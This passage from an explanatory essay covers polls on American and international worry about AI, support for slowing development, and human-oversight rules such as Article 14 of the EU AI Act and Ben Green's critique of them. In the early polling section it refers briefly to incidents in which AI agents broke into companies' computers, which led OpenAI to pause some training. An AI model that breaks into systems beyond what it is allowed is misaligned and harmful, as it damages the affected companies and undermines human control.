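| AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | about 62% (August 2025) | 62% (October 2026) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| The government should not use AI to choose military targets | 49% (August 2025) | 57% (October 2026) |

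The September figure for Quinnipiac's question, in the first row, comes from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, whose other main figures match those in Quinnipiac's own release. Given the two polls' margins of error, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so a small increase in worry is possible but a large one is unlikely.

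Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* is the source for the second and fourth rows, from a poll that included 3,526 registered voters. Voters were no more likely than a year earlier to think AI might endanger humankind, although the news had given them new reasons to think so. They were clearly more opposed than before to letting AI choose military targets. That change may be unrelated to the incidents, because Americans were already debating limits on the military's use of AI in March 2026, when YouGov asked about it.

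The remaining figures, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, cover only the weeks after the first disclosures. The 3-point rise could be chance in a poll of 1,277 people. It also followed a month in which an Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of human extinction and several AI companies called for a slowdown. If people did become more worried, these warnings may have contributed as much as the break-ins.

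Worry can also change quickly without any such event. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, a year before the incidents.

So far, the incidents seem to have had little effect on general attitudes. One reason may be that so many people were already worried. Another is that the agents broke into companies' computers, which most people never noticed, whereas a failure that cut off their electricity or emptied their bank accounts would affect them directly. The incidents had a clearer effect on OpenAI, which paused some of its training.

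### The same technology in other countries

Concern about AI varies widely between countries, even though people in most of them can use much the same chatbots. This suggests that concern doesn't depend mainly on what AI can do. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in the median country of the 25 surveyed. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

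South Korea ranked lowest for concern even though its people had watched Lee Sedol lose to AlphaGo nine years earlier, which suggests that seeing a machine defeat a national champion does not make people permanently wary. South Koreans may have been reassured as professionals adopted the programs and the game survived, or they may worry less for reasons unrelated to Go.

National conditions clearly matter, but it is harder to say which ones. Trust in government and economic prospects are two candidates. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Part of that difference may come from the samples, because online surveys in poorer countries tend to overrepresent urban and better-educated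 people. Rich countries such as Italy and South Korea also differ from each other.

Comparing countries at one time can't show why concern changes. The Melbourne researchers asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in their 2025 study. Over that period, people in those countries on the whole became less trusting of AI and more worried about it, while their use of it increased. Americans changed in the same way, so American politics can't be the whole explanation. Better AI could have caused the change across these countries, but so could the large increase in news about it.

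In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry after a week of public warnings in September 2026. Over longer periods, opinion seems to change more slowly. Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reports the firm's fifth annual survey, in which 54% of people across 32 countries said that products using AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, but Ipsos concluded that opinions about AI were not changing as fast as the technology. Together, these surveys suggest that national conditions explain much of how worried a country is, and that ChatGPT's arrival raised worry in many countries at once. They give little sign that each later improvement in AI raised it further.

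### Slower, but ahead of China

Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast both before and after the incidents. The share was 63% in Pew's February survey, 71% in a May poll by YouGov (2026) and 64% in the AP-NORC survey at the end of September. These differences don't show a rise and fall, because Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said AI was moving too fast.

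Support for restricting AI development depends on whether pollsters ask about slowing, pausing or stopping it. In Reuters' September poll, 55% said slowing it down would be good and 13% said it would be bad. In a Politico poll the same month, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News found that very few people wanted to stop AI altogether. Many people who want a slowdown would evidently reject a ban.

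People may not want to accept the consequences of a slowdown, either. CBS News also found that most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. If China doesn't slow down, the United States can't both slow down and stay ahead for long. When Reuters asked people to choose, 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put staying ahead of other countries first. Kulveit and colleagues would expect that preference to weaken if people saw another country gaining an advantage, but no poll has tested this yet.

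People agree more on keeping AI under human control. According to Labow, eight in ten thought this should be an extremely or very important priority for the U.S. government, with little difference between the parties. Reuters found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

This broad support had produced little federal action by October 2026. Six leading developers had agreed to voluntary principles, including work with independent auditors, but the agreement set no consequences for breaking them, and Congress had not passed a law. Public distrust of politicians may be part of the reason. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. Candidates may gain few votes by promising regulation if voters expect the government to do it badly.

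### Laws that require a human supervisor

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turned the demand for human control into law for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its decisions and halt it with a "stop" button or similar control. Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system. For systems that identify people remotely, for example from a face on camera, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another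 article requires the organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The EU meant most of these duties to apply from August 2026. In July it postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Nobody yet knows how well Article 14 works.

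Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automation research suggests that making overseers aware of automation bias, or adding a second person, may achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act concentrates on developers and so neglects how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. They want the technical standards accompanying the Act to draw on research into how people work with AI.

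In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies from various countries. Some restricted decisions made without any human involvement, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required the human's part to be "meaningful". All assumed that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues that the evidence shows they mostly can't.

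If he is right, such rules can be harmful as well as ineffective. A government can adopt an unreliable algorithm and defend it by pointing to the official who reviews its decisions. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the official takes the blame, although she had little chance of preventing it.

Suppose an agency uses a program to flag benefit claims as fraudulent, and a rule requires a caseworker to approve each flag. She gets 200 a day, which leaves her less than two and a half minutes for each. If 20 are wrong and she catches 10% of them, 18 honest claimants lose their benefits every day with her signed approval. Without the rule, the agency might have had to show that the program was accurate enough to use by itself, and might have been unable to do so.

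Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that the people meant to oversee it can do so. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve the plan before the agency goes ahead. The Swedish breast screening trial produced this kind of evidence about radiologists working with AI.

One reply to Green is that catching mistakes is only one reason to keep a person involved. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists others, such as giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, and slowing a process down. Another is applying a principle that the algorithm leaves out, as the judges in Virginia may have done with young defendants. A caseworker who can tell claimants why they were refused and how to appeal is useful even if she rarely spots an error. This weakens Green's case against having a person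 involved, but not his case against treating that person's presence as proof that the system is safe.

Defenders of Article 14 can also point out that it requires that people can *effectively* oversee a system. A strict regulator could therefore keep a system off the market if tests showed that overseers missed most of its mistakes, and would then be asking for much the same evidence as Green does. But a lax regulator could accept a training course, a stop button and a name on a form. The lax reading is more likely unless regulators or courts insist on tests with real users, because developers assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses.

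EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender formally makes the final decision.

A minority of judges improved on the algorithm in bail decisions, which supports a narrower version of Green's argument. Some people can supervise some systems, but giving the job to whoever holds the post won't identify them. An agency could test its caseworkers by planting known mistakes in their work, give the difficult cases to those who catch the mistakes, and stop using the program if nobody can.

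Green's alternative requires public institutions that people trust to examine the evidence. That may be hard to arrange in the United States, where two thirds of adults told Pew in February 2026 that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.
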